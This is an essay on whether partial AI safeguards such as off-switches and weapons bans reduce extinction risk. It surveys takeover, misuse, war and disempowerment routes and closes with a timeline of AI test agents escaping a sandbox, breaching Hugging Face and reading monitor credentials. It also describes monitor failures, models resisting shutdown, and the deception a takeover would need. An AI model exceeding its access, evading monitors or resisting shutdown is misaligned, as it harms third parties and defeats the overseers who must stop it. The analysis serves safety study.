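# Do partial AI safeguards, such as off-switches and bans on autonomous weapons, reduce the risk of human extinction?

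## What is being claimed, and what would count as lowering extinction risk?

A partial safeguard against artificial intelligence (AI) is a measure that limits one use, system or kind of failure of AI without limiting how capable AI becomes. Examples include emergency off-switches and bans on weapons that pick their own targets. In September 2026 the US Congress was considering an AI Guardrails Act, a Stop Rogue AI Act and a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). A ban on superintelligence would go far beyond a partial safeguard.

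Many people who warn about AI fear that it could cause human extinction. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that listed this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction risk is the probability that all humans die, so it doesn't include disasters that leave survivors, however terrible. Researchers disagree about whether partial safeguards lower it. Some think these measures reduce lesser harms but barely change extinction risk. Others think that each safeguard lowers the total risk somewhat, or that modest rules make stronger ones easier to adopt later.

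### The systems and the safeguards

The dispute is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An automated training process sets such a model's weights, the hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers that determine what it does. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can adjust those numbers by hand to give the model a particular goal. The weights are stored as a file, so anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

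An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. This can happen without the system being conscious or hostile, since more resources and continued operation can be useful for many tasks, including harmless ones. Loss of control means that people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose system.

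Four kinds of partial safeguard come up again and again in the debate.

- **Off-switches.** An off-switch is the technical means, together with the authority, to stop a running AI system. The versions in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) run from software that halts a single request or agent to a proposal for chips that do not work without a valid licence.
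- **Fallback systems.** A fallback system is a weaker but more trusted system, or a manual procedure, that takes over when someone switches the AI off. A hospital that keeps paper charts, and staff who still know how to use them, has one.
- **Rule-based systems.** A rule-based system is software whose behaviour follows rules written by people, not patterns learned from data. The case for keeping such software in critical roles, railway signalling for instance, is that engineers can read the rules and work out in advance what it will do.
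- **Use bans.** A use ban prohibits applying AI to a given purpose and leaves the building of AI alone. The best-known proposal concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decision once activated; António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, has called for a ban on these "killer robots", as Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* recounts.

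The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and his co-authors work, uses "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let the world stop frontier AI development on demand. Despite its name, this international off-switch falls outside the definition of a partial safeguard, because its purpose is a halt, an enforced international stop to the development of more capable AI.

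### Extinction, catastrophe and disempowerment

Extinction means that no living human remains. For example, a misaligned superintelligence could cause extinction by taking over the resources that people everywhere need to survive.

A catastrophe does enormous harm but leaves survivors, as when an engineered virus kills fifty million people and then dies out. Permanent disempowerment might leave everyone alive, and even comfortable. It could happen if governments and companies handed more and more decisions to AI systems that act too fast for people to follow, until nobody had a realistic way to take those decisions back.

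Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), counts the permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans as an existential catastrophe, though he grants that this is open to question. He loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation. Scher and his co-authors think that permanent disempowerment by AI would plausibly end in extinction, because the systems might wipe out humans either to stop them from building competitors or as a side effect of pursuing other goals. A safeguard against disempowerment lowers extinction risk only to the extent that disempowerment would lead to extinction.

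A claim that AI could cause extinction also needs more evidence than a claim that it could cause a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that people live far apart, in very different circumstances, and that some could adapt even after an unprecedented global disaster. Anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction has to explain why intervention would fail, and why survival and recovery would fail too. Sienicki and Sienicki treat each step as a separate claim that needs its own evidence, so showing that AI could crash the financial system or start a regional war is not enough to show that it could cause extinction.

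A measure can therefore save many lives in expectation while barely reducing extinction risk. In an invented example, eight billion people are alive, and over a given period there is a 20% chance of an AI-assisted disaster that kills 100 million people and a 0.1% chance of extinction. Multiplying each probability by its death toll gives 20 million expected deaths from the disaster and 8 million from extinction. A safeguard that halves the chance of the disaster would prevent 10 million of those 28 million expected deaths, but extinction risk would stay at 0.1% if the disaster could not have led to extinction.

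If the chance of extinction is instead 10%, extinction accounts for 800 million expected deaths. The same safeguard still saves 10 million lives, but that is now little more than 1% of the total expected deaths. The proportion of expected deaths it prevents therefore depends on how likely extinction was to begin with.

This affects how to read the best recent survey of expert opinion on AI mitigations, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, and could see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years under business as usual. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, only five risks remained above 10%, but all 24 stayed above 5%.

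So the panel expected ordinary measures to do real good. But the top level of the severity scale began at, for example, one million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and the scale didn't distinguish a disaster of that size from human extinction. An expert could give these answers and still believe that mitigations do nothing to prevent extinction. The same study cites an earlier forecasting tournament in which participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, but that estimate is for a different event over a much longer period.

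### The argument, step by step

The case against partial safeguards runs as follows.

1. Partial safeguards act on deployed applications: a weapon, a trading program, a company's customer-service agent.
2. Disasters caused by AI as a tool, however large, would probably leave survivors.
3. Extinction would come from general systems more capable than people, acting on goals of their own.
4. Such systems result from the growth of general capability, which partial safeguards by definition do not limit.
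5. The safeguards therefore miss the source of extinction risk.

Scher and colleagues state the middle steps most clearly. They say increasingly capable AI tools might bring about harms including economic upheaval, war, biological weapons and police states, but judge that humanity can probably survive all of them. They think the "greater and more irreversible risk" comes from systems that stop being passive tools.

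The opening step is weaker than it looks. It describes use bans well but doesn't fit off-switches, which can act directly on a general model. Axios reported that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. That order targeted the models themselves rather than one application, though it doesn't settle whether anyone could shut down a system that resisted.

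Steps 2 and 3 are judgements about where the danger lies, and other researchers locate it differently. Sienicki and Sienicki treat harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment as separate pathways alongside autonomous misalignment, with different causes and remedies. They do not show that any of these ends in extinction, and they acknowledge that they offer no probability. According to a Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the book's thesis depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The answers affect how much partial safeguards can help. If alignment is easy, more of the remaining extinction risk will come from human misuse and conflict, so limits on particular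 uses could address a larger share of it.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from step 4, because a safeguard that acts only on lesser harms could still reduce extinction risk if those harms contribute to larger ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes misuse as enabling misalignment, and competitive pressure as making accidents worse. A commentary in TIME attributed present harms and extinction risk to common causes, such as private companies' free rein over computing power and data. Both are reasons to look for a connection, but they don't establish how strong it is.

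### Three claims that are easily confused

People who accept some form of this argument draw conclusions of very different strength. Some conclude that partial safeguards have no effect on extinction risk ("no-effect"), some that they have a small effect ("small-effect"), and some that the remaining risk is unacceptable whatever effect the safeguards have ("not-enough").

Yudkowsky comes closest to the no-effect claim. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he says that blocking one coal plant leaves the world slightly less warm, but that the danger from superintelligence doesn't shrink proportionally in this way. He argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would still leave humanity "100% dead after slightly more time", because researchers would leave a closed company for other jobs, rivals would buy the chips, and companies would build data centres elsewhere if one state banned them.

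This is a strong argument about partial or local attempts to slow AI research, but Yudkowsky is not discussing off-switches or bans on particular uses of AI. Extra time is also worth something if people use it, for instance to negotiate the worldwide law he wants. His side also supports hardware for shutting AI down. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website that accompanies his book, compares AI to nuclear reactors and calls for chips and data centres that regulators can rapidly shut off.

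Michael Dickens, who favours an international ban on superintelligence until someone can prove it safe, holds that weak rules have a small marginal effect and help mainly by making stronger rules possible. His examples include mandatory safety tests and export controls on chips, so his conclusion may not apply to fallback systems or weapons bans. Even a small effect would matter, because with eight billion people alive, lowering extinction risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives in expectation.

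The claim that partial safeguards are not enough comes from David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal who initiated the 2023 statement. In January 2026, he called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems and added: "Other mitigations may reduce the risk, but not to an acceptable level" (Krueger, 2026). He names no particular safeguards, and "other mitigations" covers everything short of the ban, including measures much more ambitious than an off-switch.

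Krueger's sentence is also consistent with a large reduction in risk. Krueger thinks extinction could be more likely than not. If the risk were 50% and all the other mitigations together halved it, a 25% chance of extinction would remain, which few people would call acceptable. It is therefore a misreading to quote Krueger as evidence that partial safeguards are useless.

Krueger gave his reasons in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee. He said that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. He added that developers can instil goals only approximately, and that a small error might be fatal with a superintelligent system. These criticisms of testing and alignment research explain why he expects the remaining risk to be high, but they are little help in estimating how much an off-switch or a ban on certain uses would reduce the risk of extinction.

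Scher and colleagues report that many experts see around a 10% chance that future AI advances cause human extinction. They call this unacceptable because the nuclear industry and other fields adopt stringent precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They describe a halt as the only acceptable mitigation for misalignment and AI takeover, and write that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still not be enough. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom the campaign group ControlAI quotes, applies the same standard when he asks for regulation that "reduces the risk to an acceptable level".

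The claim that partial safeguards don't reduce extinction risk enough therefore depends on an estimate of the initial risk and on how much risk is acceptable, as well as on what the safeguards do. Two people can agree on exactly what an off-switch would do and still disagree about whether the result is good enough. The claim that partial safeguards have no effect is much easier to refute with evidence, because one realistic route to extinction that a partial safeguard would block is enough.

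All three claims assume that a safeguard does no harm. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), denies this for mandatory kill switches. Any assessment of a safeguard has to allow for the possibility that it raises extinction risk, as well as the possibility that it lowers the risk too little.

### Three tests for a safeguard

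A route to extinction is a chain of steps by which AI could kill all humans. Sienicki and Sienicki note that blocking an essential step can reduce the risk from that route, but that a claim about overall risk must also account for the alternative routes and any weaknesses they share. This suggests three questions to ask about each safeguard.

**Coverage** is whether the safeguard lies on a route to extinction and, if so, how much of that route's probability passes through the step it guards. **Effectiveness** is how likely the safeguard is to work at that step when someone needs it, which may be long after its designers tested it and under much worse conditions. **Bypass** is how likely extinction is to happen another way if the safeguard blocks that route.

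Yudkowsky's example of a state that bans data centres shows why a measure needs all three. The ban is not a partial safeguard in the sense used here, but it is easy to score. Coverage is high, because companies train frontier models in data centres. Effectiveness within the state could also be high, because a government can refuse permission to build. Bypass is close to certain, because the chips would go to another state or country and training would continue there.

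## By what routes could AI cause human extinction?

Researchers have described four main routes by which AI could cause human extinction. A misaligned system could take over. People could misuse AI, above all to make pathogens. AI could start or worsen a war between great powers. Or people could gradually lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. The hardest part of each route to explain is usually how it would end in the death of every person on Earth.

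### Killing most people and killing everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, examines the last step. Michael Vermeer led the study, working with an engineer and a mathematician, and describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed.

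The team examined how an AI might use nuclear war, pathogens or climate change to kill everyone. They didn't count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as extinction. They asked whether an AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try.

This is a demanding standard. Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To bring eight billion people below 5,000, a disaster would have to kill all but about one in 1.6 million. Many of the survivors would be people the disaster had failed to reach because they were on remote islands, on ships or in communities that had cut themselves off.

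The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Nine countries hold about 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched them all, the explosions would miss many people, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. Fires in the areas with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Vermeer's article calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat because a combination of pathogens could probably reach nearly 100% lethality. The report is more guarded, judging by the passages in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. It could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. In both, the main obstacle to extinction is that communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening.

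Deliberate heating of the planet came closest to disproving the hypothesis. If AI only sped up ordinary climate change, people could still move towards the poles. But industry can make gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and Vermeer's team estimated that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave nowhere habitable. The team accepted this as a true extinction threat, though they acknowledged that it was unclear what AI would contribute.

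Across all three scenarios, the team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or missile launchers;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. He also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that had all four, perhaps without meaning to. One of the four, the ability to run without human maintainers, is easy to overlook. Today's AI depends on power stations, repair crews and chip factories, and RAND researchers expect that this infrastructure would almost certainly shut down after enough people died. An AI that killed most people while it still depended on them would probably stop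 working before it could kill the rest.

The paper also describes ways the standard might be lower. An attacker could combine methods, for example by releasing a pathogen and then firing nuclear weapons at the places where people survived. A much smaller population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so extinction could come long after the original attack.

### Takeover by a misaligned system

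A takeover that ends in extinction needs roughly these steps:

1. Developers build a system that can plan over long periods and act with little supervision.
2. Its goals differ from the ones they intended, and their tests miss the difference.
3. The system obtains computing power, money or equipment beyond what its operators meant it to have.
4. People don't notice in time, or can't stop it.
5. The system gains lasting control over things that people need.
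6. It kills everyone, or uses up what they need to live, and keeps its own machines running afterwards.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) adds recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps build more capable versions of itself before people understand them. This would leave less time to test them and intervene. Sienicki and Sienicki say it could amplify the risk but is not a required step. They point out that AI research assistants might also speed up work on defences.

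Current AI systems appear to lack several of the abilities they would need to cause human extinction. According to Axios, AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that systems at the time couldn't cause a loss of control. However, Axios reports that AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously in ways that resemble the feared behaviour.

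The Existential Risk Observatory thinks RAND misunderstood this route. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, it argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. It gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's nine million. The Observatory concludes that an AI would need far less force to gain control than to kill everyone, and that once in control it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

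The Rotterdam example shows that a few deaths can make people submit, but not that an AI could make them do so. The Dutch surrendered to an army that could occupy their cities, and they could expect most people to survive the occupation. A commenter on the Observatory's post objected that loss of control doesn't make nuclear weapons better at wiping out humanity. A reply argued that whoever controls a population can order part of it to kill the rest, as rulers have done in past genocides.

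The Observatory is right that the order of events matters, because a takeover would remove some of RAND's four requirements. RAND argued that nobody could overheat the planet unintentionally, since the work would be enormous and would have to be hidden from human observers. After a takeover, an AI would not need to hide anything. If it ran vast industries for its own purposes, it could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect, without aiming to cause extinction. It would still need to survive without human maintainers.

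### Deliberate or reckless misuse

A person or group that intends to kill could misuse an AI system that does exactly what its user asks. For such misuse to cause extinction through a pathogen, the AI would have to give the attackers knowledge or labour they lacked. The attackers would then have to make and release the pathogen, and it would have to spread faster than medicine and quarantine could stop it. Finally, something would have to reach the people who had isolated themselves.

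The early steps are more credible than the last one. The RAND report, as the Observatory quotes it, considers it plausible that various human actors could attack with a novel pathogen in future. But a successful attack would be far from enough to cause extinction. According to the report, an AI acting for itself would need either human helpers or generally capable robots. The Observatory replied that the AI could hire people, perhaps with money from hacked banks. That would help with releasing the pathogen, but hired killers would be much harder to find, pay and direct once society had collapsed.

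Human attackers have the same difficulty, because they would have to survive their own pandemic and then continue the attack while electricity, transport and communications failed. An AI that could run without human maintenance might continue the attack for them, but it would already have much of what it needed to take over. Misuse would therefore lead to extinction either through a pandemic that left almost no survivors or through an AI that was already close to being able to take over.

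Recklessness is even less likely than malice to lead directly to extinction. RAND found extinction implausible in all three of its scenarios unless an actor was deliberately seeking it. A laboratory accident or a carelessly designed experiment could still kill enormous numbers of people. Someone could also release an AI agent without adequate controls, but if that agent then gained power for itself, the later steps would be those of a takeover.

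Measures against AI-assisted pathogens could limit the help that AI gives, restrict the supply of materials or contain the outbreak. In the greenhouse-gas scenario, an attacker would have to produce hundreds of megatons of chemicals while evading international monitoring, so inspectors might detect the attempt whether or not AI was involved.

### War between great powers

RAND researchers considered three ways in which AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government could deliberately give AI a role in nuclear decisions. AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, either with political messages that make a strike seem necessary or with false technical data. An AI could also gain unauthorised control of nuclear systems through computer networks.

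In *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke identify six ways in which AI systems in, around or against nuclear forces could make escalation more likely. They also discuss swarms of autonomous weapons, which could add to this risk if they made a conflict harder to contain, and the barriers to using such swarms.

For AI-related war to cause extinction, AI would first have to help cause or worsen a crisis. Deterrence, human oversight and diplomacy would have to fail, and the fighting would have to spread. The aftermath would then have to kill everyone, including people far from any target.

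Both ends of this chain are in doubt. Later in 2025, RAND researchers examined six ways AI could cause the next big war and concluded that these were unlikely to trigger one directly. They argued that leaders tend to manage crises instead of escalating them, and that nuclear deterrence still discourages aggression. The extinction study found that even a full nuclear exchange would probably leave survivors.

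The Observatory complains that RAND treats two of its three nuclear scenarios as serious risks, yet calls them non-existential only because a single nuclear winter is unlikely to kill everyone. This is a good reason to worry about AI in nuclear command, but it doesn't show that nuclear war would cause extinction, and the Observatory gives no further argument that it would.

War more plausibly adds to extinction risk through the other routes. It could kill people who had survived a pandemic, or leave a weakened population exposed to later disasters. Governments at war might also deploy AI systems before testing them properly. A measure that prevented an AI-related war could therefore lower extinction risk somewhat, even if the war would have left survivors.

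### Gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route that requires neither a rogue system nor a sudden jump in capability. One of its six authors, David Krueger, has called for a ban on more powerful AI. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures broadly serve human needs largely because they depend on human work and thought. People also steer these institutions openly, by voting or by choosing what to buy. But the paper contends that the dependence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

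People have money to spend because other people need their labour. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did the same work better and more cheaply, most people would lose their main source of income. Without redistribution on an unprecedented scale, companies would increasingly produce for those who still had money, possibly including AI systems.

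States currently need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that impoverishes its citizens loses tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear with "rentier states", which rely on revenue from oil or similar sources and can be less responsive to their citizens. An AI-run state might need its people even less, and automated surveillance and policing could make protest much harder.

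Culture has had a similar limit, because an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems produced and spread most ideas, a harmful ideology could persist without human followers and do more damage than earlier ones.

Competition would push people along this route even if they disliked where it led. A company that insisted on close human supervision could lose business to one that didn't, and a cautious state could fall behind its rivals. Remedies in one area might create problems in another. If governments taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would be protected from poverty, but governments would no longer depend on their citizens' taxes and would gain economic power over them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to stop this process, and that nobody has a concrete,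 plausible plan for doing so.

AI could disempower people in relative or absolute terms. In "relative disempowerment", people would remain comfortable but lose their share of influence over an economy that grows mostly for purposes other than theirs. In "absolute disempowerment", they would struggle to meet basic needs, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because supply chains for human necessities deteriorate. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a simpler model of the same process, in which capable AI spreads, people lose economically viable work, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive.

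Only the absolute version could cause extinction, and the step from poverty to extinction is the least supported part of the argument. High prices alone wouldn't kill a family that grows its own food. Someone or something would have to take the land, divert the water or ruin the climate everywhere, and people would have to be unable to resist. Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance might fail because the state would no longer need its citizens and could suppress protest early. Extinction could also happen without anyone intending it, just as humans have wiped out other species without meaning to by taking over their habitats. RAND found that extinction requires a deliberate actor, but its three scenarios didn't include this kind of displacement.

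The route also requires AI to keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity? (2026)*, a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these accounts, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while people still did much of the necessary work, companies and governments would continue to depend on them.

### Why takeover is not a model for every route

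Safeguards fail differently on each of these routes, which is the main subject of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis by Sienicki and Sienicki from October 2026. For a takeover, they list seven factors that affect the danger: a system's capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence and strategic competence, how far its behaviour departs from what its designers intended, and the weakness of the safeguards around it. This last factor, *W*, covers failures in testing, prevention, monitoring, containment, intervention and governance. A higher *W* means weaker protection.

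Their shorter list for misuse contains capability, access, the severity of the human misuse and *W*. It leaves out autonomy and strategic competence because a person can supply the plan.

This is why they refuse to use takeover as a "universal template". A single formula that multiplied all the factors would give a risk of zero whenever one factor was zero, so an AI with no autonomy would count as perfectly safe even if it gave a terrorist accurate instructions. A safeguard that limits autonomy could greatly reduce the danger of takeover but do almost nothing about misuse.

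The analysis gives neither a scale for *W* nor an estimate of its size. It also uses the same letter for every route, even though a company could have strong protection against requests about pathogens and weak protection against a model that copies itself. In practice, *W* needs a separate value for each route. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly warn that combined scores can hide a serious weakness in one place behind improvements elsewhere.

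They keep survival and recovery out of *W* altogether. Their reasoning, applied to extinction alone, gives this formula:

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction given catastrophe) + P(extinction without catastrophe)

Here a catastrophe is an event that affects the whole of civilisation. The final term covers extinction without such an event, such as people slowly dying out after losing their land and resources.

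The formula also shows that a safeguard can prevent catastrophes yet raise the chance that a catastrophe, if one occurs, ends in extinction. Suppose that ten of 100 possible futures contain an AI catastrophe, and one of those ten ends in extinction. If a safeguard prevents five of the catastrophes that people would have survived, the chance of extinction given a catastrophe rises from one in ten to one in five. That figure alone makes the safeguard look harmful, even though it has prevented five disasters and the overall chance of extinction is still one in 100. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore insist on looking at the total risk as well as the chance of recovery.

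### Are these routes plausible?

Much of this concerns systems that don't exist yet. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, has said that an AI doomsday is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust, according to Axios. Geoffrey Hinton, who takes the danger more seriously, told CNN that anyone who estimates its probability is "just making a wild guess".

Sienicki and Sienicki partly accept the complaint that extinction scenarios are science fiction, because stories about the motives and strategies of future machines can become more detailed than the evidence supports. They reply that researchers can already study some steps in these scenarios, such as how failures spread between connected networks. But the evidence is weakest for the steps that would turn a catastrophe into extinction.

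*Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, is similarly cautious, stating that human extinction may seem unlikely but that nobody can rule it out. It lists AI and engineered biology among the newer threats.

In Scientific American, Vermeer argues that humans could destroy themselves without AI, and that stopping AI development would sacrifice large benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He would instead reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the chemicals that could overheat the planet and improve surveillance for pandemics. These measures would work against human attackers as well as AI. He also supports AI safety research, partly because it reduces smaller but more certain harms.

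The Observatory answers that RAND gave no reason why a far more intelligent system would limit itself to three known methods. One commenter countered that even such a system would have a limited set of tools, and that critics should describe a method RAND had missed. Neither argument can settle the dispute, because RAND can't rule out a weapon that nobody has thought of, and claims about such a weapon can't be tested.

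The choice of weapon matters less for partial safeguards than this exchange suggests. Whatever method a misaligned system eventually used, it would first need access to resources and would have to avoid being stopped. People can try to block both steps without predicting the weapon.

AI takeover most fully explains how everyone could die, because the initial disaster would leave an actor with power, time and no effective opposition, who could kill the survivors. Misuse and war usually need some further event to reach the last survivors. An account of extinction through gradual disempowerment has to explain why people would lose even the means of subsistence. This comparison supports the claim that extinction risk comes mainly from general systems more capable than people, but it doesn't rule out that partial safeguards could interrupt such systems earlier.

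In the table below, a tick marks a step that an outside measure could block, at least sometimes. An outside measure changes a system's access, use or surroundings, but not its goals or general capability.

| Route | How it begins | How the danger grows | Why people fail to stop it | How the last survivors die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Developers build a highly capable system with unintended goals | The system gains computing power, money or equipment ✓ | People miss the warning signs or can't shut it down ✓ | It kills them or uses up what they need, and runs without human maintainers |
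| Misuse | Someone who wants mass death gets useful help from AI ✓ | The attacker makes and releases a pathogen, or mass-produces potent greenhouse gases ✓ | Inspection, medicine or quarantine fails ✓ | Follow-up attacks reach isolated groups, or nowhere remains habitable ✓ |
| Great-power war | AI misleads leaders or gains a role in nuclear decisions ✓ | A crisis turns into a large nuclear exchange ✓ | Deterrence, human oversight and diplomacy fail ✓ | Hunger, cold or a later disaster kills people even in remote places ✓ |
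| Gradual loss of influence | AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work | Companies and states replace people in order to compete ✓ | Voters, workers and consumers lose the power to reverse the change ✓ | People everywhere lose the land, energy and food they need |

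## Can an off-switch stop a dangerous AI system in time?

For an off-switch to work, someone has to notice that an AI system is dangerous, and someone with authority has to decide to stop it. People or machines then have to carry out the order, and the system has to stay off. The delays add up, and a failure at any of the four stages can defeat the attempt. If, for illustration, each stage had a 90% chance of success and the failures were independent, the shutdown would succeed only about 66% of the time.

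Emergency switches are common on factory floors, where each one stops a particular machine. An AI system is harder to stop because it may run on computers in several data centres around the world (The Indian Express, 2026).

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on two models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were trying to solve the test and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions.

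The warnings began weeks earlier, around 26 May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the research network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded a shared software service and it failed. Staff investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it with extra protections, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

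Agents were back on the public internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. They first obtained confidential information from Hugging Face's live systems at 04:38 on 11 July, and the intrusion continued until 13 July. Hugging Face detected it largely with its own AI, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days later, it still didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

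At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert, this time because agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so, which is how OpenAI realised its agents were the attackers, according to Willison in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

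The dates and times in OpenAI's report give these delays:

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring alert on 27 June | Staff begin stopping the tests on 19 July | 22 days |
| Agents reach the internet on 8 July | Alert on 19 July | 11½ days |
| Agents first obtain Hugging Face's confidential information on 11 July | Alert on 19 July | Just over 8 days |
| Alert on 19 July | Staff begin stopping the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes |
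| Staff begin stopping the tests | OpenAI shuts down one more version of the model, on 29 July | 10 days |

Hugging Face had stopped the attack six days before OpenAI used its off-switch, so the switch did nothing to end it. Most of the delay came from noticing the danger and deciding what to do. Shutting the agents down should have been relatively easy, because the tests ran on systems OpenAI controlled and the agents were trying to solve a test, not to take over.

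Most of what the public knows about those decisions comes from OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the decision of 27 June, the alert of 5 July and the shutdown on 19 July. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

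### Noticing the danger

The developer, or a company using its model, is usually best placed to notice a problem, but noticing it can take minutes or months. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests and found three incidents since April in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies. Anthropic therefore took about three months to notice the earliest incident.

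Companies increasingly use AI to monitor other AI, because people can't review everything that thousands of agents do. Anthropic tested one such monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight every time, Axios reports. Anthropic designed the attacks for this test, so the results don't measure how often the monitor would miss ordinary misbehaviour. But they show that when the monitor misses an attack once, it may miss it every time, so repeating the same check adds little protection.

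In tests, some models have resisted shutdown or got around monitoring. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) treats such behaviour as a sign that loss of control is a near-term concern.

OpenAI has since expanded a monitoring system that examines a model's written reasoning and actions. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, since the agents had been on the internet for three days by then, but OpenAI was judging its own system after it already understood the case. The monitor would also be less useful against a model whose written reasoning didn't reveal what it was doing.

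An earlier alert would not have been enough by itself either. OpenAI had alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and the hacking tests still went ahead.

### Deciding to stop it

After an alert, someone has to decide whether it justifies a shutdown. Inside a company, this can take minutes if the staff on duty have the authority to act. It takes longer if they have to consult others or worry about interrupting valuable work over a false alarm.

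Under its new rule, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It also aims to notify them within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something concerning. If both steps work as planned, a pause should follow within about an hour, compared with more than five and a half hours on 19 July. The agents needed almost 13 hours to get from a single Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines, so a pause within an hour would probably have prevented the worst of the breach.

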